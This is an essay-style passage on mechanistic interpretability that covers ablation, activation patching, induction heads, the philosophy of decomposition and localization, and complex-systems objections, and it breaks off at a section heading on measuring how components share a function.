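# Mechanistic interpretability and functions that no single component performs

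## What it means to explain a network by its parts

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They usually divide the network into parts and describe what each part does. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they do not design the parts to do particular jobs. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Researchers then have to find out what the parts do, much as biologists do with an organism.

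In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

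This method runs into difficulty when no single part performs the function being explained. A network may translate a sentence, for example, although none of its parts translates anything. Some critics hold that such functions in complex systems belong to the whole, so it doesn't make sense to explain them by saying what the parts do. Defenders answer that a part can contribute to a function without performing all of it. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what a network's parts are and how researchers test them.

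### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the model's next token.

Between input and output, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Each vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way the layers affect one another.

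Two kinds of layer add to the stream. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which operate in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head distributes weight over that position and the earlier ones. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head "attends" to that token. The head then adds a transformed copy of that token's vector to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the vector at that position and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer.

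At the end, the model multiplies the finished sum by a matrix, U, to get the scores:

logits = U × (embedding + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers)

Multiplying a sum is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so the score of any token splits into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer. Real models also rescale the sum before this step, so the split is exact only if the scale is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues leave the rescaling out. The split is only a partial explanation of a transformer by its parts, because what a head adds depends on what earlier layers have already put into the stream. It shows which part made each contribution to the output, but not the earlier computation that made the contribution possible.

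A *component* is any part of a network that an explanation treats as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in the space of the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). A component's *function* is what it contributes to a specified behaviour of the whole network. A *circuit* is a set of connected components hypothesised to carry out a given behaviour.

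### Removing parts and swapping their outputs

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means removing it or replacing its output with an uninformative value, and see what changes. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero is not a special value. With either method, the rest of the network may receive inputs unlike any it received in training. According to the documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, zero ablation has this problem by construction.

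Ablation is also imprecise. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry many pieces of information, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that damages any of these may make the model answer incorrectly.

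Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the score of "Paris" rises and the score of "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the result has little to do with the language or the type of question. Patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify the components that carry information about the language.

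The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome"; Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run, which they call denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. The two tests give different results exactly when components share a function. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. An experimenter who ran only one kind of test could therefore wrongly conclude that a component plays no part in a behaviour.

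### Induction heads: two components, half a task each

The best-known circuit in language models continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the circuit makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name Dursley keeps coming back. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model splits the name into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley". The circuit then works like this:

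1. At the first "ley", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds a mark to the stream, in effect "the token before this one was Durs". Researchers call it a previous-token head.
2. When "Durs" turns up again, a head in a later layer compares it with the marks at earlier positions. The match is at "ley", so the head attends there.
3. The same later head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

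The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works even on repeated sequences of random tokens. But Olsson and colleagues found that once a model had acquired the circuit, it got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because it now predicted "Dursley", which had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

Researchers call only the later head an "induction head", although neither head continues the pattern by itself. Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads in their small model relied entirely on a previous-token head to determine where to attend. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the position of B and the position of the second A share no information at the start, so one layer of attention has to supply some before another can use it.

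An experiment by Olsson and colleagues suggests that the two halves are real sub-tasks and not only a convenient description. Ordinary one-layer transformers do not develop induction heads, and they also lack the sudden improvement, early in training, in using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning). The researchers changed the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token and its predecessor, which builds the previous-token head's function into the network. With that half of the task supplied, a single layer could do the rest, and one-layer models showed the sudden improvement as well.

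Ablations support the importance of the circuit, with limits. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They called the evidence for small models with MLP layers only suggestive, and they had no ablations for their largest models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effects of zeroing every induction head in three models that were learning artificial token sequences from context. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

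These results establish that the heads matter, but not what each one does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between showing that a component is causally relevant, identifying its role, and working out how the roles depend on one another. In the induction circuit, the later head depends on the earlier one, so removing either should stop the copying. An ablation alone would therefore not reveal which head leaves the marks and which one uses them. In GPT-2, an older model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the heads produce the same behaviour through a different division of labour, in which the earlier head passes on the *position* of the previous A and the later head attends one place further along.

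### From Broca to integrated systems

Philosophers of biology had a vocabulary for this kind of explanation long before transformers existed. In *Discovering Complexity*, first published in 1993, Bechtel and Richardson (2010) study how life scientists discover mechanisms and describe two linked strategies. Decomposition divides a system's overall activity into sub-tasks and its structure into parts. Localization assigns a sub-task to the part or parts that carry it out.

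Explanations of this kind tend to pass through stages. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) illustrates them with research on language in the brain. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This is *direct localization*, which assigns a whole function to a single component. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several tasks involved in language and assigned them to different areas, which is *complex localization*. Accounts at this stage usually treat processing as a one-way sequence. When researchers then discover feedback, the model becomes an *integrated system*, in which parts still have distinct tasks but also influence one another's activity.

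Bechtel's example of an integrated system is the visual system of the macaque. Anatomists counted 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections among them, about a third of the possible number. Most of the connections they found run in both directions. Yet some regions mainly process colour and others shape or movement. Bechtel requires such components to have only "first-order independence", enough to say what each one does while granting that others modulate it.

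Direct localization is the least informative stage even when it succeeds. Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* points out that it identifies *what* produces an effect without explaining *how*, so the original question comes back one level down. A failed localization can teach more, because asking why it failed reveals something about how the system works. Ylikoski requires the system to be "nearly decomposable", Herbert Simon's term for a system whose components are affected more by interactions within their own subsystem than by interactions between subsystems. If a system badly violates this condition, it is an open question whether people can understand it at all.

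The induction circuit is a clear case of complex localization, because its two sub-tasks are carried out in different places. It also slightly resembles an integrated system, since the earlier head's output determines where the later head attends. But within a single pass, information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones. It loops back only when the text the model outputs becomes part of its next input.

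### Many parts for one function, many functions for one part

One function may need many parts, as induction needs two heads, and one part may also serve many functions. The word "distributed" can lead readers to confuse these two facts.

A single induction head can also perform several functions. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that met their definition of an induction head by copying repeated random tokens, but also helped translate between English, French and German. Another such head sorted made-up phrases like "purple snake" by category, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the correct category. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

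A function may need many components, and a component may serve many functions, but either can be true without the other. Ten heads might share one function and do nothing else, and a single neuron might carry out two functions by itself. When a function needs many components, an explanation can't name one component that performs it, and the remedy is to look for sub-tasks. When a component serves many functions, no single description of what it does is enough, and the remedy may be to state the context or to divide the network into different units.

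A versatile part is sometimes not a problem, because it may be doing one general thing in every case. Olsson and colleagues suggest that their translating head may always find something similar to the present token earlier in the text and promote what came next. This would produce copying on random tokens and translation on parallel sentences in two languages. If they are right, the head has one sub-task that several functions use. Ylikoski allows for this in the brain, since localization does not require a region devoted to one function, or even a continuous region.

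Components can divide the work less neatly than that. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have one set of induction heads that copy single tokens and a separate set that copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. The ablation thus separated two functions that the name "copying" had combined.

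### What the two sides disagree about

Critics and defenders often seem to mean different things by localization. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some successful explanations in neuroscience violate both. Some supporters of interpretability also tie its prospects closely to localization. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), the more extensively an AI system supports localization, the more mechanistically interpretable it is.

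Other defenders, such as Kästner and Crook (2024) in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, don't require sub-functions to line up with neurons or layers. They allow a component to be a circuit or a pattern spread over many neurons, and they treat decomposability as a matter of degree. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in an image-recognition network. It spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, so no single neuron accounts for it. Researchers still described it as a series of steps in which simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow that description, and the new network responded to test images much as the original did.

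In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true set of parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so different divisions may suit different purposes. Hu and colleagues likewise treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. But if researchers may redraw the parts whenever a localization fails, critics can fairly ask what result would count against the approach.

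The dispute is therefore about how much localization an explanation by parts requires. If it requires a single component for each whole function (direct localization), then any distributed function is a counterexample, including the one that the two heads of the induction circuit perform together. A weaker requirement could be that a function divide into sub-tasks, each belonging to some component, even if that component is scattered across the network or has that role only in a stated context. Under this requirement, showing that a function is distributed is not enough to refute the explanation by parts. The critic has to show that the function has no such division, or none that helps to explain, predict or control what the network does.

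## The argument from complex systems, premise by premise

The most developed case against explaining complex systems by their parts comes from philosophers of science, many of whom write about the brain. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls them holists. Holists think that some behaviours of a system need an explanation in terms of global patterns, because no account of what the individual parts do will explain them. Burnston reconstructs their reasoning in order to reject it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

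1. A mechanistic explanation must assign functions to parts.
2. A function belongs to a part only if the part has it independently of the rest of the system.
3. In a complex system, a part's role depends on context, on interaction with other parts and on the overall structure of the network.
4. Therefore the parts of a complex system have no functions to assign, and mechanistic explanation fails.

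The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject a premise or show that neural networks are not complex in the relevant way. According to Burnston, holists accept that brains have parts that scientists can describe separately, such as types of cell, and that some behaviours of a complex system may be simple enough to decompose. For the rest, they recommend explanations that use the mathematics of networks or equations for how the state of the whole system changes over time.

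### Why both sides keep the first premise

A defender could escape the argument by denying that mechanistic explanation has to assign functions to parts. Silberstein and Chemero anticipate this move. They argue that supporters of mechanism must either stretch the term to cover the explanations in neuroscience that don't use localization and decomposition, or admit that these are counterexamples.

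Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, objects to stretching the term because a mechanistic programme with no commitment to identifying parts and their operations would lose its force as a standard for explanations. Burnston, who is on the other side of the dispute, agrees. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, use "mechanism" permissively, for any causal system whose organized parts together produce the behaviour of the whole, but even they require each component to contribute something to that behaviour. Interpretability researchers also have a practical reason to keep the premise. If no component had a role, they would have no reason to ablate or patch one component rather than another.

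### Near-decomposability as a measure of independence

The other two premises concern how independent the parts of a system are, and independence comes in degrees. The usual measure is near-decomposability, a condition Ylikoski takes from Herbert Simon. By Simon's 1962 definition, each subsystem's short-run behavior is almost independent of what the other subsystems are doing at the time, and its long-run behavior depends on them only in an aggregate way. A company's accounts department would meet this condition if its staff depended on one another from hour to hour, but on the sales department only through the sales department's monthly total.

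We can picture a nearly decomposable system as a table in which the entry *a*(*i*, *j*) is the strength of component *j*'s influence on component *i*. If we list the members of each subsystem next to one another, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and the values outside the blocks are small. The subsystems would be completely independent if the outside values were all zero, and there would be no subsystems if the outside values were as large as those inside.

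The blocks don't have to be compact regions of space. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* points out that in Simon's examples, such as families and banks, the strength of the interactions determines the boundaries between subsystems. A subsystem scattered across a network can therefore be as independent as one whose members are side by side.

Near-decomposability makes a system easier to understand. As Rathkopf explains, scientists can develop a theory of each subsystem and then combine the theories to predict the whole, without keeping track of every element at once. Rathkopf calls a system *non-decomposable* when the behaviour of any component, even over a short time, depends on the behaviour of many other individual components. A component here can be a single element or any group of elements smaller than the whole system, so a non-decomposable system has no nearly independent subsystems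 at any scale.

Simon also gave a reason to expect near-decomposability in nature, in a parable that Povich and Craver retell. Two watchmakers are often interrupted. Tempus has to hold every piece in place until the watch is finished, so he loses all his work at each interruption. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies first, loses only one of them each time, and thrives. The parable suggests that systems that remain stable under random disturbance will probably consist of nearly independent parts. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because training adjusts all the parameters together instead of assembling finished pieces. Povich and Craver would reply that the argument depends on stability and not on the order of assembly, but then it matters how much random disturbance a network has to withstand.

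Whether a transformer is nearly decomposable depends on how strongly its components influence each other. Each attention head reads from a stream to which every earlier component has added something, so a transformer looks non-decomposable from its wiring alone, but a connection can have little effect. The induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' small model, for example, could have drawn on many sources but relied on only one kind of head. The architecture doesn't show how strong these influences are, so researchers have to measure them, and a transformer may be nearly decomposable for some behaviours but not others.

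### The evidence that a part's role depends on the rest

Most of the holists' evidence supports the third premise. Silberstein and Chemero emphasise interactions that reach across a system and depend on timing and context. They argue that where these occur, scientists can't isolate functions in distinct parts and instead explain phenomena by the properties of the network and its dynamics. Burnston reports that they count both ordinary cognitive capacities and conditions such as schizophrenia and autism among the phenomena explained this way. In a follow-up chapter, Silberstein (2021) adds that most complex biological systems have features, related to context and global constraints, that violate localization and decomposition.

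Rathkopf has the clearest worked example, which concerns the spread of disease. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz simulated a population as a ring in which each person had links to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. They then went through the links and, with a fixed probability, rewired each one to a person chosen at random. Finally they let an infection spread along the links. The standard equations for such an infection divide the population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) people:

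dS/dt = δR − βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI − δR

Here β is the rate of transmission, γ is the rate of recovery, and δ governs how soon recovered people become susceptible again. In the usual version everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Watts and Strogatz replaced that assumption with their network. They found that rewiring a very small fraction of the links drastically shortened the average path between two people, while their circles of acquaintance remained almost as cliquish as before. These few long-range links allowed a much less infectious disease to reach half the population, even though cliquishness should contain a disease, because infected people mostly meet others who have already had it.

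Rathkopf argues that nobody could have explained this by dividing the population into parts. Treating each person as a part doesn't help, because decomposition is meant to avoid tracking every element. The groups S, I and R are not independent, because the population has a fixed size and anyone who leaves one group immediately joins another. Clusters of friends don't work either, because a cluster's risk depends immediately on whether its outside contacts are infected. The explanation needs what Rathkopf calls a pattern variable, such as average path length. Someone could know how many people there are, how many links each has and how each interaction works, and still not know the value of that variable.

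Pattern variables can also explain what happens at a single place. A road's betweenness is the proportion of shortest routes between all pairs of intersections that run along it. Researchers predicted traffic density in San Francisco and Boston better when they combined betweenness with the demand for travel to places along each road than when they used demand alone. Each road has its own betweenness, but calculating it requires a map of the whole city.

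Rathkopf draws a "hard line" from such cases, holding that mechanistic explanation is appropriate for nearly decomposable systems and network explanation for large systems that are far from decomposable. In support, Rathkopf can quote Bechtel and Richardson, who wrote that scientists eventually have to give up decomposition and localization as organization explains more of a system's behaviour and the distinctive functions of its components explain less.

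These examples show that non-decomposable systems exist and that scientists can explain some of their behaviour. It's less clear that brains or language models resemble them. The people in the epidemic model are interchangeable, and an epidemic is not a task they divide among themselves. Attention heads have different weights and at least sometimes do different jobs. Rathkopf also thinks that network explanations work best when everyone agrees on what the nodes are, which is often controversial in neuroscience and equally so in interpretability.

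Weiskopf (2016), in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, thinks of mechanisms as machine-like, with discrete parts that each have a dedicated function, and reviews evidence that brain regions are not like this. In one review of 35 brain-scanning studies, the average task involved 3.3 regions and the average region took part in 3.4 tasks. An analysis of 135 tasks found about six regions per task. Another analysis, of 1,127 tasks, mapped which regions tended to be active together and found that the resulting networks shared regions more than they shared connections. The brain seems to reuse the same regions in different combinations. Weiskopf concludes that some regions may have no identifiable cognitive function outside the group they are working with.

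The counts are weaker evidence than they look. As Burnston notes, they vary with how researchers sort tasks into types. They also don't show whether a region does something different in each task or the same thing every time, as the translating induction head may do. Weiskopf gives an example of the first, more troublesome possibility, in which part of the temporal lobe may contribute to recognising objects on one occasion and faces on another, depending on which other regions are active.

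Even if shared parts don't prevent explanation, Weiskopf shows that they make two ordinary methods less useful. Intervening on a shared region can disturb several functions at once, and activity in a region that serves many functions is poor evidence that any particular one is in progress. Interpretability researchers face the first problem when they ablate an attention head that serves several functions, and the second when they infer what a model is representing from a neuron's activity.

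### Four objections to interpretability from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott apply ideas about complex systems to AI. They make four separate arguments, and only the one about emergence is close to the holists' reasoning.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that AI models are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only at a certain level of complexity. They argue that interpretability researchers should start from high-level properties, just as meteorologists predict the weather without tracing every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that the organization of the components is more informative than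 the components in isolation.

Povich and Craver distinguish several meanings of "emergence". A property is *organizationally* emergent if the whole has it only because of how the parts fit together. Two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, although neither can do so alone. All mechanisms have properties like this, so organizational emergence is compatible with mechanistic explanation. A property is *ontically* emergent if the parts, their activities and their organization together are not enough to explain it. This would rule out a mechanistic explanation of the property, but it's hard to see how it could apply to a neural network, whose outputs follow from its inputs and weights by known arithmetic. A property is *epistemically* emergent if people are unable to predict it from what they know of the parts. This is a serious possibility for a model with billions of parameters, but it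 is a limit on human knowledge that better tools may shift.

The comparison with meteorology supports less than Hendrycks and Hiscott want. A meteorologist who explains rain by the arrival of a cold front has named a part of the weather, though one much larger than a molecule, and said what it does. Williams and colleagues reject the essay's charge of reductionism on similar grounds. Mechanisms exist at many levels, and someone who studies them need not regard the lowest level as the most important or real.

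Hendrycks and Hiscott argue separately that no short description of a large model is possible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could hold in mind might have to fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph were enough, they reason, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. Whether a system has a short description is a separate question from whether its parts are independent. A telephone directory has no short summary, although its entries are independent of one another. Two quantities, path length and cliquishness, explain a good deal of the epidemic model's behaviour, even though its parts are highly interconnected. The argument is convincing when applied to summaries of an entire model. It has less force against a short account of one behaviour, such as induction, and experimenters can test case by case whether such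 an account exists.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle edge cases that no simple rule covers. An explanation that keeps only the main features will leave out these cases, which are often where the risks lie. This is a good reason not to treat a simplified explanation as proof that a model is safe. But it applies to every simplification, including representation engineering, the approach they prefer, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons.

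In their last argument, about the field's record, Hendrycks and Hiscott list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision, barely changed in one study when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones when researchers switched datasets. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also count sparse autoencoders, a method for finding new units inside a network, among the disappointments, and they call the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent".

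That verdict is too harsh, because researchers have worked out induction heads and rebuilt a curve-detecting circuit by hand. Still, those successes concern fairly simple functions. The record is a fair reason to doubt that the methods will easily extend to whole models, but it is much weaker evidence that mechanistic explanation is impossible in principle. Saliency maps assign importance to parts of the input, so their failure is little evidence about whether the network's components have functions. The BERT and Chinchilla results are more relevant, because they suggest that what a component does depends on context. They support the third premise, but whether they also support the conclusion depends on the second premise.

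### Interaction and the Watt governor

Some critics argue that if a system's parts interact, none of them has a job of its own. Bechtel answers a well-known version of this argument from the philosopher Timothy van Gelder, who compared two devices for keeping a steam engine at a steady speed.

Van Gelder compared two devices for regulating the speed of a steam engine. One is the centrifugal governor that James Watt used. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with hinged arms. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The other is an imaginary computer program that would regulate the engine through a sequence of distinct operations, such as measuring the speed and calculating a correction. Van Gelder held that only the program is "homuncular", meaning that each component performs one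 operation, as if the components were a team of little agents. In Watt's device, the speed of the wheel, the angle of the arms and the opening of the valve all affect one another continuously.

Bechtel replies that Watt's governor also has parts with different jobs, even though they influence one another in a loop. The valve controls the flow of steam, and the flywheel turns at a speed that depends on the flow. The arms convert that speed into an angle, and the linkage moves the valve according to that angle. Any explanation of why the governor needs arms has to mention this conversion.

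Bechtel grants van Gelder that the jobs done by the parts of Watt's governor don't match the steps of the program, since no part calculates a correction. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the governor has no division of labour. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they look inside a network for the steps a person would use to solve a problem. If they don't find those steps, the network may still divide the work in another way.

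A governor has only a handful of parts, however, and holists are mainly concerned with systems that have thousands or millions. Rathkopf allows that mechanistic explanation can succeed in small networks. So the governor is a counterexample to the claim that interaction alone prevents parts from having functions, but it doesn't show that we can identify functions in a very large system. For brains, Bechtel relies on neuroscience instead. In *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001), he uses studies of memory to argue that dynamical analysis is founded on decomposition, though he calls such decomposition "extremely challenging".

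### Functions that belong to a part only in a context

Burnston accepts that roles in the brain depend on context, interaction and network structure, but rejects the premise that a function must belong to a part independently of the rest. Burnston calls the view behind that premise *atomism*. An atomist specifies each part's function with as little reference to the surrounding system as possible, then combines these functions to explain the whole. Atomists can admit that a part needs the right conditions to work. For example, a muscle fibre can't move a hand if there is no hand. But they hold that a change in conditions can only stop a part from performing its function, not give it a different one.

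Burnston agrees with holists that atomism is false of complex systems, but atomism is only one way to decompose a system. Another is *contextual decomposition*, in which researchers assign functions within a stated context and expect some assignments to change when the context does. Burnston requires that researchers be able to specify what a part is doing within a given context. Different parts must also have different profiles, meaning that their functions vary across contexts in different ways.

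The main example is MT, an area of the visual cortex. Neuroscientists long described it as the area that uses information from an earlier area, V1, to represent motion. Later experiments showed that its cells also respond to depth, which the brain can work out from the slight difference between the images in the two eyes. Activity in MT predicts how animals judge depth, much as it predicts how they judge motion, and researchers can alter these judgements by stimulating the area electrically. The two kinds of response are statistically independent, so MT can represent depth in an object that isn't moving, and motion when there is no depth information.

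An atomist cannot divide MT into a motion part and a depth part, because 94% of its cells respond to both, and the map of depth preferences cuts across the map of motion preferences. If the atomist instead assigns MT one function broad enough to cover motion, depth, and the tilt and slant of surfaces, such as "processing visual information", that description would also apply to many other areas. Burnston concludes that MT has several functions and that the context determines which it performs. MT still differs from an area like V4, which represents another range of features in other contexts.

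This is a good counterexample to the second premise. MT's role depends on context, as holists say, but neuroscientists can still state that role, use it to predict judgements, and change those judgements by intervening. They can do this without finding a single function that MT performs in all circumstances.

Burnston gives similar answers for interaction and network structure. In one experiment, monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor through an electrode in the brain. The same cells in the motor cortex contributed to both tasks, but their firing followed a background electrical rhythm differently in each task, and both patterns recurred reliably.

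A study of memory bears directly on Rathkopf's argument because the researchers used betweenness. People drove around a virtual town, visiting shops, and later answered questions about either the distances between the shops or the order of their visits. A region deep in the temporal lobe was central to the network for both kinds of question. Areas at the front of the brain were more central for questions about order, and parietal areas, further back, for questions about distance. The researchers took these differences as clues to what each region was doing. So scientists can use a global measure to discover a division of labour and don't have to choose between the two kinds of explanation.

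Most of this evidence is correlational, as Burnston acknowledges, though some comes from interventions. For example, researchers impaired memory formation in rats by disrupting the synchrony between two brain regions. Burnston also claims only that complexity does not imply that decomposition will fail. Some systems may still have no useful decomposition, and holists could be right about those.

### What would count against contextual decomposition

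Contextual decomposition can seem too easy to achieve. Burnston calls its functional assignments "open" because researchers may amend them whenever they explore a new context. Suppose a component performs function F in context C, but someone finds an input in C on which it does something else. A defender can always split C in two and assign the component a different function in each part. If this can go on indefinitely, every context may shrink to a single input. The "functions" would then only record what the component did on each occasion, which is possible for any system.

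Silberstein has raised a version of this objection. According to Burnston's *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, Silberstein argues that mechanists can accommodate complexity only by weakening decomposition and localization until they and the holists are describing the same facts in different words, which would make the dispute merely verbal.

Part of Burnston's answer is that a real function holds across some changes of circumstance. MT represents depth whether or not the object is moving, so "MT represents depth" is a prediction about untested stimuli. The researcher's job is to find out which changes alter a part's function.

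Burnston also requires an explanation of the switch from one function to another. If the system has a mechanism that recognizes the context and reorganizes the parts accordingly, the change of function can itself be explained mechanistically. An experiment on mice illustrates how to look for such a mechanism. The mice had to remember a stimulus during a delay, compare it with a second stimulus, and lick to the left if the two matched or to the right if they didn't. The correct response to the second stimulus therefore depended on the first. Disabling a motor area during the delay impaired the mice's choices, which it should not have done if frontal areas made the comparison and the motor area only carried out the result. Disabling frontal areas impaired choices only if done while the first stimulus was on view. The researchers concluded that the frontal areas passed on the stimulus's identity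 and that the motor area helped to make the comparison.

It can also be hard to decide how much context an explanation should include. If a part's function depends on the context, and the context depends on what the system was doing before, the explanation may have to include more and more of the system's earlier activity. Burnston concedes that some systems could be so tightly integrated that no context can be separated from the rest of their activity. According to *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024), biologists looking for molecular mechanisms often define them in relation to the boundaries of the cell, so they don't add contexts at will. A language model has no equivalent of a cell membrane around a task, so researchers have to draw the boundary themselves.

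These points let us state what would refute a contextual decomposition. Researchers must first define the contexts by something other than the component's own behaviour, such as the type of input or the state of another component that switches its function. They then assign functions on one set of inputs and use them to predict what interventions will do on new inputs from the same contexts. The decomposition fails if the predictions are wrong and dividing the contexts more finely doesn't improve them until there are nearly as many contexts as inputs. It also fails if the components all have the same profile, because then it doesn't divide the work among them. And if no identifiable part of the system accounts for the changes of function, the decomposition leaves those changes unexplained, as holists say it must.

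So some results would count against the claim, provided that researchers specify in advance which contexts it covers. The components that the DeepMind team identified in Chinchilla did worse when the format changed slightly. This counts against the claim that they perform the task in general, but not against a much narrower claim about the original format. A defender who narrowed the claim only after seeing the result would have to make a new prediction and test it on inputs that were not used to set the new limits.

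## How components can share a function, and whether the shares can be measured

When several components share a function, each may do part of the work, any one of them may be able to do all of it, or they may achieve something together that none achieves alone. The words "shared" and "distributed" don't distinguish these arrangements. Researchers can tell them apart by ablating different combinations of the components and measuring how well the network still performs.

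### Scoring a network with some of its parts removed

The researcher needs a score for the behaviour, such as the average gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Let N be the set of components under study. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the network's score when the researcher ablates every component of N outside S, minus its score when all of N is ablated. Then v(∅) = 0, and v(N) is the full score measured from that baseline.

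Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used this definition to study genes and nerve cells. They borrowed it from game theory, where v(S) is what a group of players, S, can earn together without the others.

Suppose a function involves only two components, A and B, which together score 10. If the sharing is *additive*, A alone might score 6 and B alone 4. If it is *redundant*, either alone scores 10. If it is *synergistic*, each alone scores 0.

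The loss from removing A is the full score minus what B achieves alone, and the loss from removing B is the full score minus what A achieves alone. The *interaction* is the part of the joint loss that the separate losses don't account for:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

| | Additive | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only A intact | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Score with only B intact | 4 | 10 | 0 |
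| Loss from removing A | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Loss from removing B | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Loss from removing both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Interaction | 0 | +10 | −10 |

In the redundant case, the separate losses add up to zero, even though removing both components destroys the function. In the synergistic case, they add up to 20, twice the full score, because the same 10 points are counted once for A and again for B. Kaufman and colleagues use scores gained rather than lost, which reverses the sign, so a positive interaction in their results means synergy.

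A distributed function is one that no component performs alone. A fully redundant function is therefore not distributed, since more than one component can perform it alone. It is hard to find by removing one component at a time because another component can still perform it.

Real components usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The induction circuit is close to the synergistic extreme, because neither of its two heads can continue a pattern without the other. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a case on the redundant side in GPT-2. Removing a group of heads along with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

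### Why the score and the inputs matter

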